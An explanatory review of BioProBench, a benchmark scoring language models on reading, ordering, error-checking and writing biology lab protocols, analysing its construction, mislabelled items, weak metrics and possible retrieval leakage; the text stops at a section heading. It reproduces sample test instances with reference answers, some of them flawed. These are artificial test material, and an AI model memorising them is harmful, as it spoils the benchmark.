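# BioProBench, a Benchmark of How Well AI Understands Biology Protocols

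## What BioProBench is and how it was built

BioProBench is a dataset and benchmark for testing how well large language models handle biological protocols. A protocol is a set of written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment, including the reagents, amounts, times and temperatures. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers can use to compare models. Yuyang Liu, Liuzhenghao Lv and colleagues at Peking University introduced the dataset in *BioProBench* (2025). They turned about 27,000 human-written protocols into more than half a million exercises of five kinds. In the first four kinds, a model answers a question about a step, puts shuffled steps back in order, judges whether a step contains a mistake, or writes a protocol on request. In the fifth, it checks a step for mistakes or writes a protocol, and also writes out its reasoning.

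### Why protocols matter to automated laboratories

A protocol resembles a recipe but often leaves less room for error. One protocol in the BioProBench collection calls for anaesthetising an animal with 80 mg of ketamine and 10 mg of xylazine per kilogram of body weight. Twice that dose can kill the animal. In another, the researcher treats tissue with silver in the dark so that tiny gold particles show up under an electron microscope. If the lights are on, silver can settle where there is no gold. This mistake is arguably worse, because the experiment still runs to its end and produces an image that looks like a valid result.

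Unclear or incomplete instructions also make it harder for one laboratory to repeat another's work. In a survey that Monya Baker published in the journal *Nature* in 2016, more than 70% of the researchers who answered had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. (Protocols are only one of several causes.)

Experienced technicians fill gaps and catch misprints as they read a protocol, but someone or something must turn the prose into exact commands before a robot can follow it. This work can be laborious. *ProtoAct* (2026) annotated each of 22 cell culture protocols by hand at two levels, as a sequence of subtasks with the conditions to watch for and as a sequence of machine-readable action functions. Biologists then checked that a laboratory could carry out the result. A language model that read protocols reliably could take over much of this work, but fluent text is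 a poor sign of reliability. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an autonomous laboratory needs more than protocols that sound plausible.

The Peking University group has the same goal. In *Towards Reliable Autonomous Wet-Lab Experimentation*, Liu, Lv and colleagues present the benchmark alongside AI4S LAB, a platform meant to link prediction, experimental design, automated execution and data analysis in one loop. They argue that unreliable handling of protocols is what holds such automation back, and they built BioProBench to measure the problem.

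### Authors and versions

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 11 May 2025, revised it on 29 May, and posted a substantially longer version on 21 January 2026. According to the timeline on the group's BioProBench project card at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, the group released version 1.0 of the code and data on GitHub in December 2025, and official training and test files for each task in March 2026.

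The group then presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. They changed the subtitle from "Comprehensive Dataset and Benchmark in Biological Protocol Understanding and Reasoning" to "A Corpus and Benchmark for Biological Protocol Reasoning in Autonomous Science". In the ICML abstract, they call the collection of source protocols BioProCorpus and also present ProAgent, a system that draws on that collection when it answers.

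### From protocols to exercises

BioProBench began with 26,933 protocols from six sources, including protocols.io, where laboratories post their methods, and the journals *Bio-protocol* and *Nature Protocols*. The protocols cover 16 subfields of biology. (The paper's counts for the six sources add up to 26,932, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Next they cleaned the text and parsed it into nested steps, so that step 1.1.3.2, for example, sits beneath step 1.1.3. Many protocols have several levels of steps, and a flat list would not show which small actions belong to which stage.

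The cleaning left some errors in the text. In one released instance, the reader dissolves 1 mg of the protein fibronectin and transfers it to 50 ml of a salt solution "to make a final concentration of 20 u/ml". The concentration would be about 20 micrograms per millilitre, so part of the unit is missing. Other instances contain "5m i n" for five minutes. A human reader can correct most of these errors, but they are more of a problem in a test of whether models read quantities precisely.

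Liu and colleagues used the parsed protocols to make the five kinds of exercise. Each exercise, together with its reference answer, is an instance. The table below shows all the formats using one protocol, for growing immune cells called dendritic cells from mouse bone marrow. The error correction row is a real test instance, which Liu and colleagues also use as their printed sample. The other rows are illustrations of the remaining formats.

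| Task | What the model receives | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | "Centrifuge at 800 × g for 5 min at ___", with five temperatures to choose from | 4 °C |
| Step ordering | (a) add fresh growth factor on day 3; (b) collect the mature cells; (c) break open the red blood cells; (d) add lipopolysaccharide on day 6 | c, a, d, b |
| Error correction | A step that has the reader resuspend the cells in a medium with 500 mM β-mercaptoethanol | Wrong: the source has 50 mM |
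| Protocol generation | A request for a protocol that produces dendritic cells from mouse bone marrow | The list of steps in the human-written protocol |
| Protocol reasoning | The same altered step, with an instruction to reason before judging | An explanation that so much β-mercaptoethanol may be toxic to the cells, then the verdict "wrong" |

In the scored "error correction" test, the model only has to judge whether a step is right or wrong. It doesn't have to correct the step, although the data include a corrected version of every altered step.

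The first hundred test instances for this task, shown on the BioProBench dataset page at Hugging Face, reveal how the authors built it. Each instance contains a step, a short description of the steps before and after it, and a sentence on its purpose. Altered steps also come with the original wording and a note on what the change might do. Each protocol supplies six steps. Three are altered, one in a parameter such as a temperature or duration, one in a reagent and one in an operation, and the other three are unchanged. The whole dataset seems to follow this pattern, since its 78,202 altered steps, at three per protocol, would come from about 26,000 protocols, nearly the entire collection.

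After making the instances, the authors filtered them automatically and had biologists review them.

### How many instances there are

BioProBench reports 556,171 instances, or about 21 per protocol. This figure equals the sum of the counts for the subtypes within each task, such as questions about reagents or altered parameters. The totals listed for the five tasks add up to 579,165, which is 22,994 more. The lower figure is the better one to quote because the paper uses it everywhere else.

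The paper's figure labels 78,202 of the protocol reasoning instances "ORD", the abbreviation for step ordering. The label should almost certainly be "ERR", because 78,202 is exactly the sum of the altered parameters, reagents and operations in the error correction task. If so, nearly all the reasoning instances concern errors, and a model trained on them would mostly learn to explain why a step is wrong, and only rarely to plan a protocol.

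Only 380,697 (about 68%) of the 556,171 instances came from openly licensed sources. In July 2026 the group revised the collection to comply fully with open licences, according to its current BioProBench card. The revision left 523,784 instances and 22,413 protocols from five sources. The group also replaced the licence, which had allowed any reuse with credit, with one that requires credit and forbids commercial use.

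These numbers are hard to reconcile. The revision removed 17% of the protocols but only 6% of the instances. Either the discarded protocols supplied about seven instances each, a third of the average, or the group made new instances from the protocols it kept. It is also unclear how a fully open collection can hold 523,784 instances when only 380,697 were open before. The group may have obtained new permissions or may be counting instances it does not distribute. The ICML abstract still has the older figures of 27,000 protocols and over 550,000 instances, so anyone comparing results on BioProBench should check which release they come from.

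### What language models wrote and what people checked

People wrote the protocols in BioProBench, but language models wrote much of the test material based on them. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the wrong answer options, the altered steps and the generation tasks, and that experts reviewed a 10% sample. In the January 2026 version, they describe the language model as a constrained tool and report that experts checked every test instance. The main scores are the same in both versions.

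This matters partly because DeepSeek models are also among those tested, and a model may find it easier, or possibly harder, to spot alterations that a closely related model generated. BioProBench also lists its reliance on language models as a limitation that may have introduced subtle inaccuracies.

Some of those inaccuracies appear in the first hundred error correction instances on the BioProBench dataset page. Of these, 51 are labelled "wrong", but in four of the 51 the supposedly altered text is identical to the original. The note attached to one of the four reads "No error in text, but contextually correct as per protocol." In another, the note lists an ingredient's concentration as incorrect and gives 0.5 mM as the correction, although the human-written protocol has 0.15 mM. A model that labels this original step correct is marked wrong.

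A fifth instance fails because the alteration replaces sodium metabisulfite with sodium disulfite, which is another name for the same compound. Two more barely count as errors. One misspells the reagent EDTA as "EDAT", and the other adds "using a pipette" to a step about spreading bacteria on a plate.

Even the printed sample has a flaw. The dataset treats 50 millimolar β-mercaptoethanol as correct, but media for growing mouse dendritic cells normally contain about 50 micromolar, a thousandth of that. A "µ" probably became an "m" in the source protocol or during cleaning. The same sentence calls the medium "RPMI 1460", though the usual product is RPMI 1640. A model that flags 500 mM as an error is still right, but the reference answer of 50 mM would ruin the culture too.

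The first hundred instances in the file are not a random sample, and the page shows the 2025 release, which the group has since revised. Still, a full expert check should have caught a step labelled "wrong" that had not been changed. If the reviewers had removed or relabelled such instances before the January 2026 version, at least some of the scores should have changed. The published scores probably rest on a test set with a modest share of bad labels, perhaps one in ten among the supposedly altered steps if the first hundred instances are typical. That is too few to explain why a model misses most of the errors, but enough to make a gap of two or three points between models hard to interpret.

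### Terms used in the scoring

BioProBench keeps about 1,000 instances per task out of training and uses them as a test set to score models. For tasks where a model has to find something, it reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of items that should be flagged that the model finds. For example, if a test contains 100 altered steps and a model flags 40 steps, 30 of which are altered, its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/100, or 0.30.

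F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this comes to 0.43. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging only the one or two steps it is most sure of. But it can get a fairly good F1 by flagging every step. If half the steps are altered, this gives a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 on this task therefore means little unless precision is also reported.

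Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. BioProBench uses it in the protocol reasoning task, and the prompt for errors includes one worked example.

Data leakage occurs when test material, or the text it was made from, reaches a model before or during the test. The model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. One defence is to keep some questions secret. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for biology, published 80% of the questions in LAB-Bench, its test of biology research skills, and withheld the rest to check for models that had trained on the public ones. BioProBench's test files, including the answers, are public. Many of the source protocols were also on the open web before the benchmark existed, so a model could have trained on the original text of a test step even if BioProBench was not in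 its training data.

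## Answering questions, ordering steps and spotting errors

Question answering, step ordering and error correction have one fixed answer per instance, so a simple program can score them. In early 2025, Liu and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models on these tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the openly available DeepSeek-R1. They also tested three small models trained on biomedical text. AI companies have since replaced the general-purpose models, so the scores reflect what models could do in the spring of 2025.

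### Question answering

Guessing among the five options would get about 20% of the questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 70.27%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 67.83% and DeepSeek-V3 with 66.58%. GPT-4-turbo had the lowest score of the general models, 57.92%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,200 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

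Models did worse on numerical values than on operations, as one would expect if they were reasoning from context, because the steps around a gap often reveal the missing operation but not the missing number. For example, two protocols in BioProBench coat plastic with fibronectin to help cells stick to it. One uses 400 nanograms per millilitre and the other about 20 micrograms per millilitre, about fifty times as much. Both presumably worked for the people who wrote them, so a biologist who understood the purpose of the coating still couldn't deduce which concentration a particular laboratory had used.

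One of the paper's sample questions leaves out a waiting time, which raises the same doubt. A reader who knows the technique can rule out absurd options, but the choice between 10 and 15 minutes may depend on having seen the source. Other missing numbers can be calculated from the text. If a step involves adding 100 µl of cells to growth medium to make a 1:10 dilution, the missing volume of medium is 900 µl. The overall score combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much of the 30% shortfall comes from poor comprehension.

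Data leakage could also push scores up. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues address this with a check on altered numbers. Such a check can expose a model that reproduces memorised values, but a reader still couldn't work out an arbitrary value. The error correction scores are also evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the protocols would detect a changed number, and most of the models missed most of the changes.

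A human baseline would help show how good a score of 70% is, but the main text of the paper gives none for any task, in any version.

Liu and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well each model's confidence matched the correctness of its answers. This is usually the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. They found that more accurate models generally had better scores, and concluded that stronger comprehension brings more reliable confidence.

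But part of that link is built into the measure. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.21, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. At 58% accuracy, the same method gives 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.195, slightly better than it would have with this method, while GPT-4-turbo scored 0.340, much worse. Six of the ten general models would have had better scores if they had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence. Their stated confidence would have misled anyone who used it to decide which answers to check.

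### Step ordering

Some instances shuffle the main stages of an experiment, and others shuffle the smaller steps within one stage. Liu and colleagues used two measures. Exact match is the share of lists in which every step is in its original place. Kendall's tau gives partial credit by looking at every possible pair of steps:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

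Tau is 1 for a perfect list, −1 for a fully reversed list, and 0 on average for random orders. Suppose a protocol has five steps and a model swaps the third and fourth. Nine of the ten pairs of steps are still in the right order and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The exact-match score is 0, the same as for a list in random order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both measures, with an exact match of 51.80% and a tau of 0.81. Since about half its lists were perfect, the rest must have averaged a tau of about 0.6. In a five-step list, this would mean that nearly two of the ten pairs were reversed, compared with an average of five for random ordering.

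Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between the two measures as a sign that models grasp local relations between steps but fail to assemble the whole sequence. The scores are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that models get the overall sequence right but make local mistakes. Tau counts distant pairs of steps as well as neighbouring ones, and a model that swaps two neighbouring steps has made only a local mistake. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which pairs the models reversed.

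The exact-match scores are also slightly inflated, because they seem to leave out responses that the scoring program couldn't read. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of lists only if these responses are excluded. Counting them as wrong would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.8% to 49.6%. GPT-4-turbo's score would fall from 32.7% to 25.1%, because it failed to give a readable order almost a quarter of the time.

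A more serious problem is that exact match can understate how well a model understands a protocol, because many protocols contain steps that can change places without affecting the experiment. One protocol in BioProBench starts with three preparations: a fibronectin solution, a medium without the hormone erythropoietin and a medium with it. A researcher could prepare these in any of six orders, but only the order in the source counts as an exact match, so a model that understood the procedure completely might still lose the point. Tau reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it.

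Scorers could fix this by marking which steps depend on others and accepting any order that respects those dependencies. Until then, the exact match of about 50% is best read as a lower limit on how often the best model produced a workable order. The true figure could be well above 50% if many lists contain interchangeable steps.

### Error correction

Of the three tasks, error correction is the closest to a job a laboratory might want done, checking a protocol before someone runs it. Half the steps in the test are altered, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The ten general models scored between 56% and 65%.

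The models had similar accuracies but behaved very differently. The table shows seven of them and, for comparison, a rule that labels every step "wrong". The last column gives the share of unaltered steps that a model flagged by mistake, which follows from precision and recall when half the steps are altered.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unaltered steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
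| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.593 | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.594 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.640 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.501 | 13% |
| o3-mini | 62.3% | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.442 | 6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 56.2% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.267 | 4% |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | 50.1% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.624 | 83% |
| Label every step "wrong" | 50.0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 100% |

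GPT-4-turbo was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong, but it caught only 16% of the altered steps. DeepSeek-R1 caught two thirds of them but also flagged two in five of the correct steps.

Liu and colleagues single out DeepSeek-R1's F1 of 0.640 as the best and describe it as a strong balance. Yet flagging every step would score 0.667, higher than any model they tested. BioMistral-7B-DARE, a small biomedical model, flagged 83% of both the altered and the unaltered steps, so it couldn't tell them apart, but its F1 is still higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Accuracy is the better guide here, together with how often a model misses altered steps and how often it flags unaltered ones.

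False alarms matter even more outside the test, because far fewer than half the steps in real protocols are wrong. If the models performed as they did on BioProBench, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor GPT-4-turbo would save a careful technician much work on a 30-step protocol with one wrong step. DeepSeek-R1 would have a two-in-three chance of catching the mistake, but it would also flag about 12 good steps. GPT-4-turbo would flag only one good step, but it would most likely miss the mistake.

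DeepSeek-V3 wrote the altered steps but caught only 27% of them, fewer than most of the other general models, so writing them gave it no visible advantage.

The low recall is partly due to flaws in the test. Besides the mislabelled instances among the first hundred, several altered steps probably wouldn't spoil an experiment. In one, the reader leaves a small device under vacuum for 30 minutes to draw out the air, instead of the 15 in the source. The note attached to this step lists "unnecessary delay" among the consequences. In another, the reader coats a dish with fibronectin for two hours instead of one. A biologist without the source would have little reason to object to either step.

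Other alterations are plain mistakes. One changes an instruction to pull a needle off a syringe with pliers so that the reader uses their fingers instead. Another changes a buffer's concentration from 10 millimolar to 10 molar. Missing these errors is an important failure, but the published scores give harmless and dangerous alterations the same weight.

Some of the unaltered steps also contain errors. In one instance, "1m" in place of "1ml" counts as an error, while an unaltered step with "5m L" and "5m i n" counts as correct. To get both right, a model would have to distinguish units garbled by the text cleaning from those the authors altered. Another unaltered step calls for spinning cells "at 800×", without the "g". A strict reader might reasonably flag this as an error and would be marked wrong.

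These flaws limit how high a model can score, and nobody has measured by how much. But they would have to affect a large share of the altered steps to explain a recall of 16% or 30%. More likely, the models of early 2025 were poor at noticing wrong details unless someone pointed them out.

### Reasoning in writing before the verdict

Liu and colleagues then repeated the error task with chain-of-thought prompting. The F1 score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 0.594 to 0.714, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.640 to 0.692. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to the two models' training in complex reasoning.

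Accuracy rose for all ten general models, by an average of about 2.5 points, but it rose least for QwQ-32B (from 63.0% to 64.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 62.9% to 63.0%). Their F1 rose mainly because they flagged many more steps. QwQ-32B now caught 89% of the altered steps, but it also flagged about 61% of the unaltered ones, up from 29%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a more useful gain, with accuracy rising from 64.8% to 68.5% and both precision and recall improving.

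The modest gains in accuracy may not come from the reasoning. The new prompt also added a worked example, which could teach a model what kind of error to look for or just make it more likely to answer "wrong". A run with the example but no written reasoning would separate the effect of the example from that of the reasoning.

The written explanations also let Liu and colleagues check whether a model had found the actual error. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and the January 2026 version reports that humans checked its verdicts on 200 cases, with 94.21% agreement. That isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several reviewers. The judge seems reliable enough to compare models whose scores differ widely.

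DeepSeek-R1 had the best explanation score, 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 39%. Both models gave the right verdict on more than 60% of steps, but that figure and the explanation score probably cover different instances, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the models often reached correct verdicts by invalid reasoning. Only altered steps come with a description of the error, so the judge has nothing to compare an explanation with when a step is unaltered. If the score covers all the altered steps, a model that misses an error automatically fails to explain it. The results fit this reading, because no model's explanation score is higher than its recall.

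If so, the fair comparison is between the share of altered steps a model flagged and the share it explained correctly. o3-mini flagged 37% and explained 30%, so about four in five of its correct flags came with the right reason. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about two in three, and for DeepSeek-R1 a little over half. QwQ-32B flagged 89% but explained only 23%, so about three quarters of its correct flags had a wrong or missing reason. Such flags were most common in this model, which also flagged the most steps, as one would expect if many of its flags were lucky guesses.

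### Small biology models and later general models

The three biomedical models, BioMedGPT-10B, BioMistral-7B and BioMistral-7B-DARE, did badly on all three tasks. On question answering they scored between 20% and 28%, close to what guessing would score, and they gave no usable answer to a third to a half of the questions. On step ordering, BioMedGPT-10B failed to give a readable order 91% of the time. By the published percentages, it put two of roughly 1,160 lists in the right order.

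Liu and colleagues suggest that the biomedical models are too small, and that training on general biomedical text doesn't prepare a model for procedures. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The biomedical models have 7 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the smallest general model of known size in the comparison has 32 billion. A general model with 7 billion parameters might have done just as badly. The high failure rates also suggest that the biomedical models had trouble following the instructions, regardless of their biological knowledge.

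In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Thoth to write protocols and compared it with other models on BioProBench. These included a newer general model, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. They also tested GPT-4o, so their results can be compared with the original ones.

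| Model | Tested by | Question answering, accuracy | Step ordering, exact match | Step ordering, tau | Error correction, accuracy | Error correction, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Liu and colleagues | 70.3% | 51.8% | 0.81 | 64.8% | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 63.5% | 42.9% | 0.63 | 62.7% | 0.501 |
| GPT-4o | Sun and colleagues | 60.8% | 41.9% | 0.68 | 59.3% | 0.370 |
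| GPT-5 | Sun and colleagues | 70.6% | 48.9% | 0.73 | 67.7% | 0.597 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on question answering and error correction differs by about three points between the two groups, and its F1 on errors differs by 0.13. The groups may have used different prompts, settings or versions of the model. These differences make it risky to compare GPT-5 directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second group's results, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by about ten points on question answering, seven on exact match and eight on error accuracy, but it still got nearly a third of the questions and a third of the error verdicts wrong.

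Sun and colleagues warn that their results are for reference only, because BioProBench partly overlaps with their dataset, which makes data leakage possible. The warning matters most for Thoth, which they trained on that dataset, and less for GPT-5.

Scores for the general models of 2026 are harder to find. The BioProBench project card announces results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and refers readers to the January 2026 version of the paper, but that version has no scores for them. In the ICML abstract, Liu and colleagues still refer to ten models. The benchmark's leaderboard, which Liu, Lv and colleagues maintain in *BioPro Project*, lists only the general models of early 2025 and the group's own system. It is therefore unclear whether the models of 2026 still miss so many altered steps.

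## Writing whole protocols, and giving models the corpus

In the protocol generation task, a model writes the steps itself. Liu and colleagues score each answer by how closely it resembles one human-written protocol. Most doubts about the scores come from that choice, because two laboratories can describe the same experiment with different amounts and numbers of steps, and both can be right.

### What the models had to write

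For each protocol, DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to five easy requests, three standard ones and one difficult one. Easy requests call for simple, independent steps. Standard requests call for steps with sub-steps and some basic dependencies, and difficult requests call for at least three levels of nesting. DeepSeek-R1 had to take the reference steps from the original text and keep their numbering. The main results average over all three levels, so they don't show how much worse models do on long, nested protocols.

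It is less clear what information the models received. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues write that the context supplied with a request contains the steps a model needs, but their sample prompt has only a question. The released test file is more consistent with the sample prompt. The BioProBench dataset page lists six fields for the file: a system prompt, an instruction, an input, an output, an identifier and a type. It has no separate field for context, unlike the error correction file.

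The input field probably does not contain a passage from the protocol. A model given the steps could copy them, but the best model matched only 43% of them.

So the models probably had to infer one laboratory's procedure from general knowledge, as with many of the missing values in question answering. A biologist who often grows dendritic cells could write a workable protocol for growing them, but might spin the cells at a different speed or add the growth factor on a different day.

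### Step recall and step precision

Liu and colleagues introduced two measures that compare protocols step by step. A small language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The scoring program then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of steps, which is close to 1 when the steps mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Two steps count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7.

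Step recall = reference steps that match at least one generated step / all reference steps

Step precision = generated steps that match at least one reference step / all generated steps

Suppose the reference protocol for making a salt solution has five steps, and a model writes four: put on gloves, weigh out 9 g of salt, dissolve it in 800 ml of water, and top up with water to 1 litre. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

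| Reference step | Closest generated step | Similarity | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh 9 g of sodium chloride | Weigh out 9 g of salt | 0.85 | Yes |
| Add the salt to 800 ml of water | Dissolve the salt in 800 ml of water | 0.90 | Yes |
| Stir until the solution is clear | Dissolve the salt in 800 ml of water | 0.55 | No |
| Add water up to 1 litre | Top up with water to 1 litre | 0.90 | Yes |
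| Label the bottle | Put on gloves | 0.15 | No |

Three of the five reference steps have a match, so step recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Three of the four generated steps have a match, so step precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The model omitted the label, but "dissolve" arguably covers the stirring.

Liu and colleagues also used several older measures of overlap. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. A keyword score compares the 64 most characteristic terms in each text.

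### The scores in early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best step recall, 42.8%. The table shows six of the ten general models.

| Model | Step recall | Step precision | Keyword F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.8% | 22.6% | 0.239 | 8.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 25.8% | 0.230 | 9.37 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 24.9% | 0.226 | 8.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.2% | 26.9% | 0.246 | 10.23 |
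| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 21.0% | 0.211 | 7.11 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 35.9% | 31.7% | 0.237 | 9.26 |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for the fixed-answer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on question answering and step ordering but had the lowest step precision and BLEU of the ten models when writing protocols. GPT-4-turbo, the weakest general model on question answering and step ordering, had the highest step precision. Either writing protocols takes quite different skills from reading them, or the generation scores measure something other than knowledge of the procedure.

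Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead on recall may partly reflect how much it wrote, because a longer answer has more chances to match each reference step. If each match pairs one generated step with one reference step, Claude wrote nearly twice as many steps as the references contain, while GPT-4-turbo wrote only slightly more than the references do. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over the whole test set.

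Liu and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, this time without a worked example (zero-shot). Step recall fell for all ten general models, by about three points on average, and BLEU fell by nearly a third. They conclude that a reasoning prompt can disrupt how a model writes structured text when it hasn't been trained for it.

But METEOR, an overlap measure that gives more weight to how much of the reference an answer covers, rose for six of the ten models. Longer answers would produce this pattern, and so would a scoring program that counted some of the written reasoning as part of the protocol. The drop in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the protocols themselves got worse.

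### Do models leave out more than half the steps?

Liu and colleagues conclude too much when they take a step recall below 43% to mean that models omit or garble over half the essential steps. In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) had already given two reasons why protocols are hard to score by similarity. Similarity scores may miss small details that can decide whether an experiment works, and people can correctly describe the same procedure in coarser or finer steps.

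The salt solution shows both problems. If the model had written 90 g of salt, the solution would be ten times too strong, but the sentence would hardly have changed and would probably still match. If the model had listed its steps in reverse, both scores would be the same, because neither formula takes order into account. A model that splits "dissolve the salt" into three smaller actions, or merges it with the next step, can also lose matches without making a mistake.

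Wrong details inflate the scores and differences in step size can lower them, so a model with a step recall of 43% may have gotten more or less than 43% of the steps right. Step recall also gives every step equal weight, whether or not the experiment depends on it.

Sun and colleagues have experimental evidence of the problem with order. They trained one version of Thoth, their protocol-writing model, to maximise standard similarity scores and another with a reward that also checks the order of actions. The similarity-trained version wrote text closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 45.5 against 43.6, but scored lower on step order, with 52 against 73.

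Sun and colleagues' results for newer models also give reason to doubt that overlap measures competence. On their own test, SciRecipe-Eval, GPT-5 averaged 32.8 across nine measures, against 48.4 for ChatGPT-4o. Yet when they ran BioProBench, GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at answering questions and judging errors. They found that reasoning models often write protocols too complex for laboratory use, and GPT-5 may also have followed the required format less well. Either problem would lower its score even if it knew just as much about the experiments.

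In the January 2026 version, Liu and colleagues defend their measures by analyzing the 0.7 threshold and comparing their results with a judging model's verdicts. Both checks are useful for ranking models, because if the order stays the same at other thresholds and a judge broadly agrees with it, the ranking probably isn't just a result of the threshold chosen. But a different threshold would change the share of steps that count as missing, and a judging model is a weak check on details, since most of the models in the error correction task missed most of the altered steps.

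Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of score more directly in *BioProAgent*. They asked newer models to draft protocols from an extended version of BioProBench. They scored the drafts with ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, and had a language model judge the procedural logic. Both scores here appear to run from 0 to 1.

| System | ROUGE-L | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.107 | 0.189 |
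| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.123 | 0.285 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.097 | 0.286 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.130 | 0.322 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with ReAct | 0.116 | 0.455 |

ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, raised Gemini 3 Flash's judge score by 0.13 but lowered its word overlap. Kimi K2 had the lowest word overlap in the table, but the judge scored it as high as DeepSeek-V3.2. Still, the judge also gave low scores to every model that worked without tools, so word matching alone doesn't explain the poor results. Models are probably weak at writing protocols, but the "over half" figure doesn't measure how weak they are.

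### ProAgent and the search collection

If models don't know what a particular laboratory did, one remedy is to let them look it up. Liu and colleagues built ProAgent to do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and gives the model what it finds. A planner identifies what a request needs, a retriever searches BioProCorpus for relevant material, and a generator uses that material to write the answer. In the lay summary of their ICML paper, they describe ProAgent as using the database to double-check its work.

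Liu and colleagues report that scores rose from 70% to 85% on question answering, from 59% to 82% (F1) on finding errors, and from 43% to 62% on step recall. The gain on errors is especially notable because flagging every step as an error would score only 67%.

The starting points come from different models, though. The 70% and 59% match Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but the 43% is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's own step recall was 37%. The highest F1 on errors was DeepSeek-R1's 64%. The gains therefore reflect both the search and differences between models.

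A bigger concern is that ProAgent may have been able to look up the answers, because the test instances come from BioProCorpus, the same collection it searches. The paper's main text doesn't mention removing those protocols from the search collection before the test. If they were still there, error correction would be much easier. For example, one test step keeps human stem cells in an incubator with 10% carbon dioxide, where the source has 5%. A system that retrieved the source would only have to compare the two numbers. Retrieving the source would also make it easier to fill in missing values in question answering.

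Some of the scores suggest that the system did not copy wholesale. Liu and colleagues list a BLEU of 16.37 for their system on the project's leaderboard, compared with about 10 for the best general model. If the retriever had regularly found the source and the generator had copied it, BLEU should have been far higher, and step recall should have been well above 62%. But a system can use a retrieved number to answer a question without copying whole steps, so these scores provide little evidence about the gains on question answering and errors.

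Liu and colleagues also tested ProAgent on 108 of the 135 protocol questions in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, probably the 80% that are public. The gain was about four points, or four to five more correct answers. The standard error of a single score on 108 questions is between four and five points for most plausible scores, so a gain this small could easily be chance.

The result is consistent with ProAgent gaining much more when its collection contains the answer, but the test is too small to rule out a real gain of ten points. The cleanest check would be to remove the source protocols of all test instances, and any near-duplicates, from the collection and run BioProBench again. Until then, ProAgent's scores are best read as results for an assistant that may already have the relevant protocol in its collection. Such an assistant could be very useful in a laboratory that repeats published methods,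 but the scores don't show how it would handle a new method.

### Thoth, a model trained to write protocols

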